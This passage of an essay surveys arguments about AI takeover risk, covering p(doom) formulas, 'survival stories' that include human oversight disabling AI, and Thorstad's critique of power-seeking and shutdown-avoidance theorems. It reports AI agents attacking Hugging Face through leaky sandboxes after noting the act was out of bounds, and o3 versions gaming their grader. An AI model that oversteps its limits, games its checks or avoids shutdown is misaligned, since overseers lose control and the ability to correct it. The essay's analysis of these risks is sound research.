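Hadshar's argument treats goal-directedness separately from capability. One researcher whom Hadshar interviewed in 2023 thought that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. If that was true, there is less reason to find the descriptive reading reassuring, because even a perfect safety record for AI without lasting objectives is little evidence of how AI with such objectives would behave. So the descriptive reading doesn't lower $P(C\mid A)$, and it removes one reason for thinking it is low.

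*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula with no separate place for goals:

$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that AI transforms the economy, $p_2$ that it then takes over, $p_3$ that it is misaligned, and $p_4$ that it resists correction even though it is aligned. A forecast that AI will have no goals would lower $p_2$, and so would confidence that people can control agents. Two readers could therefore agree on a low $p_2$ while disagreeing about whether AI will have goals.

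### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side and ask how humanity might come through. They find four main ways:

- technical plateau, in which the science is too hard for AI ever to become extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that stop it from destroying humanity;
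- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. To estimate the risk, they ask how likely each layer is to hold if the ones before it have failed. If each of the four layers had a 50 per cent chance of holding, the probability of doom would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

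"AI has no goals" doesn't fit neatly into any of the four stories: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Extremely powerful AI without goals doesn't count as a technical plateau, because Cappelen and colleagues define that story so that it also rules out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. It doesn't count as alignment either, because their definition requires the AI to have goals. The forecast reading is closest to a cultural plateau with a narrower ban, one that forbids only agents. The design reading belongs with oversight, since goal-less systems could do some of the detecting. Their worry about oversight applies to those systems too, because safeguards have to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

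They also look ahead a few thousand years, which makes the forecast reading much harder to defend. If the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent is only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. A ban would have to last. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents could lead to a lasting ban, most likely if the accident is large, AI clearly caused it, and no simple change to the system would have prevented it. AI clearly caused the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack did nothing like catastrophic damage, and people can fix leaky sandboxes without giving up agents.

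### Granting the goals and doubting the danger

A sceptic can accept that AI will have goals and still reject the argument for takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, for example, Thorstad (2026) mentions the doubt about whether AI systems really have and optimise goals, but sets it aside and attacks Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it needn't be willing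 to sacrifice humanity for tea.

Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI that must quickly cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this aim, it refused to do this and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can understand what is wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was out of bounds and carried on.

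Thorstad's other target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They represent shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave, and show that most ways of reassigning the agent's values among the possible outcomes favour keeping more options open, and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there. We could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

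He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what most reassignments of those values would favour. Someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, because upbringing made the opposite unlikely. Training might similarly make harmful preferences unlikely in AI. How reliably it does so is an empirical question, and the late versions of o3 that followed their grader are a reason for caution.

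Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim about power, but does not show that the claim is false. How much this should lower $P(C\mid A)$ depends on how much someone's estimate relied on those arguments. If it persuaded a reader to halve the probabilities of both premises 3 and 4 in Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, the total would fall from about 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. To get the same reduction from the forecast reading alone, the reader would have to cut the probability of premise 2 from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.
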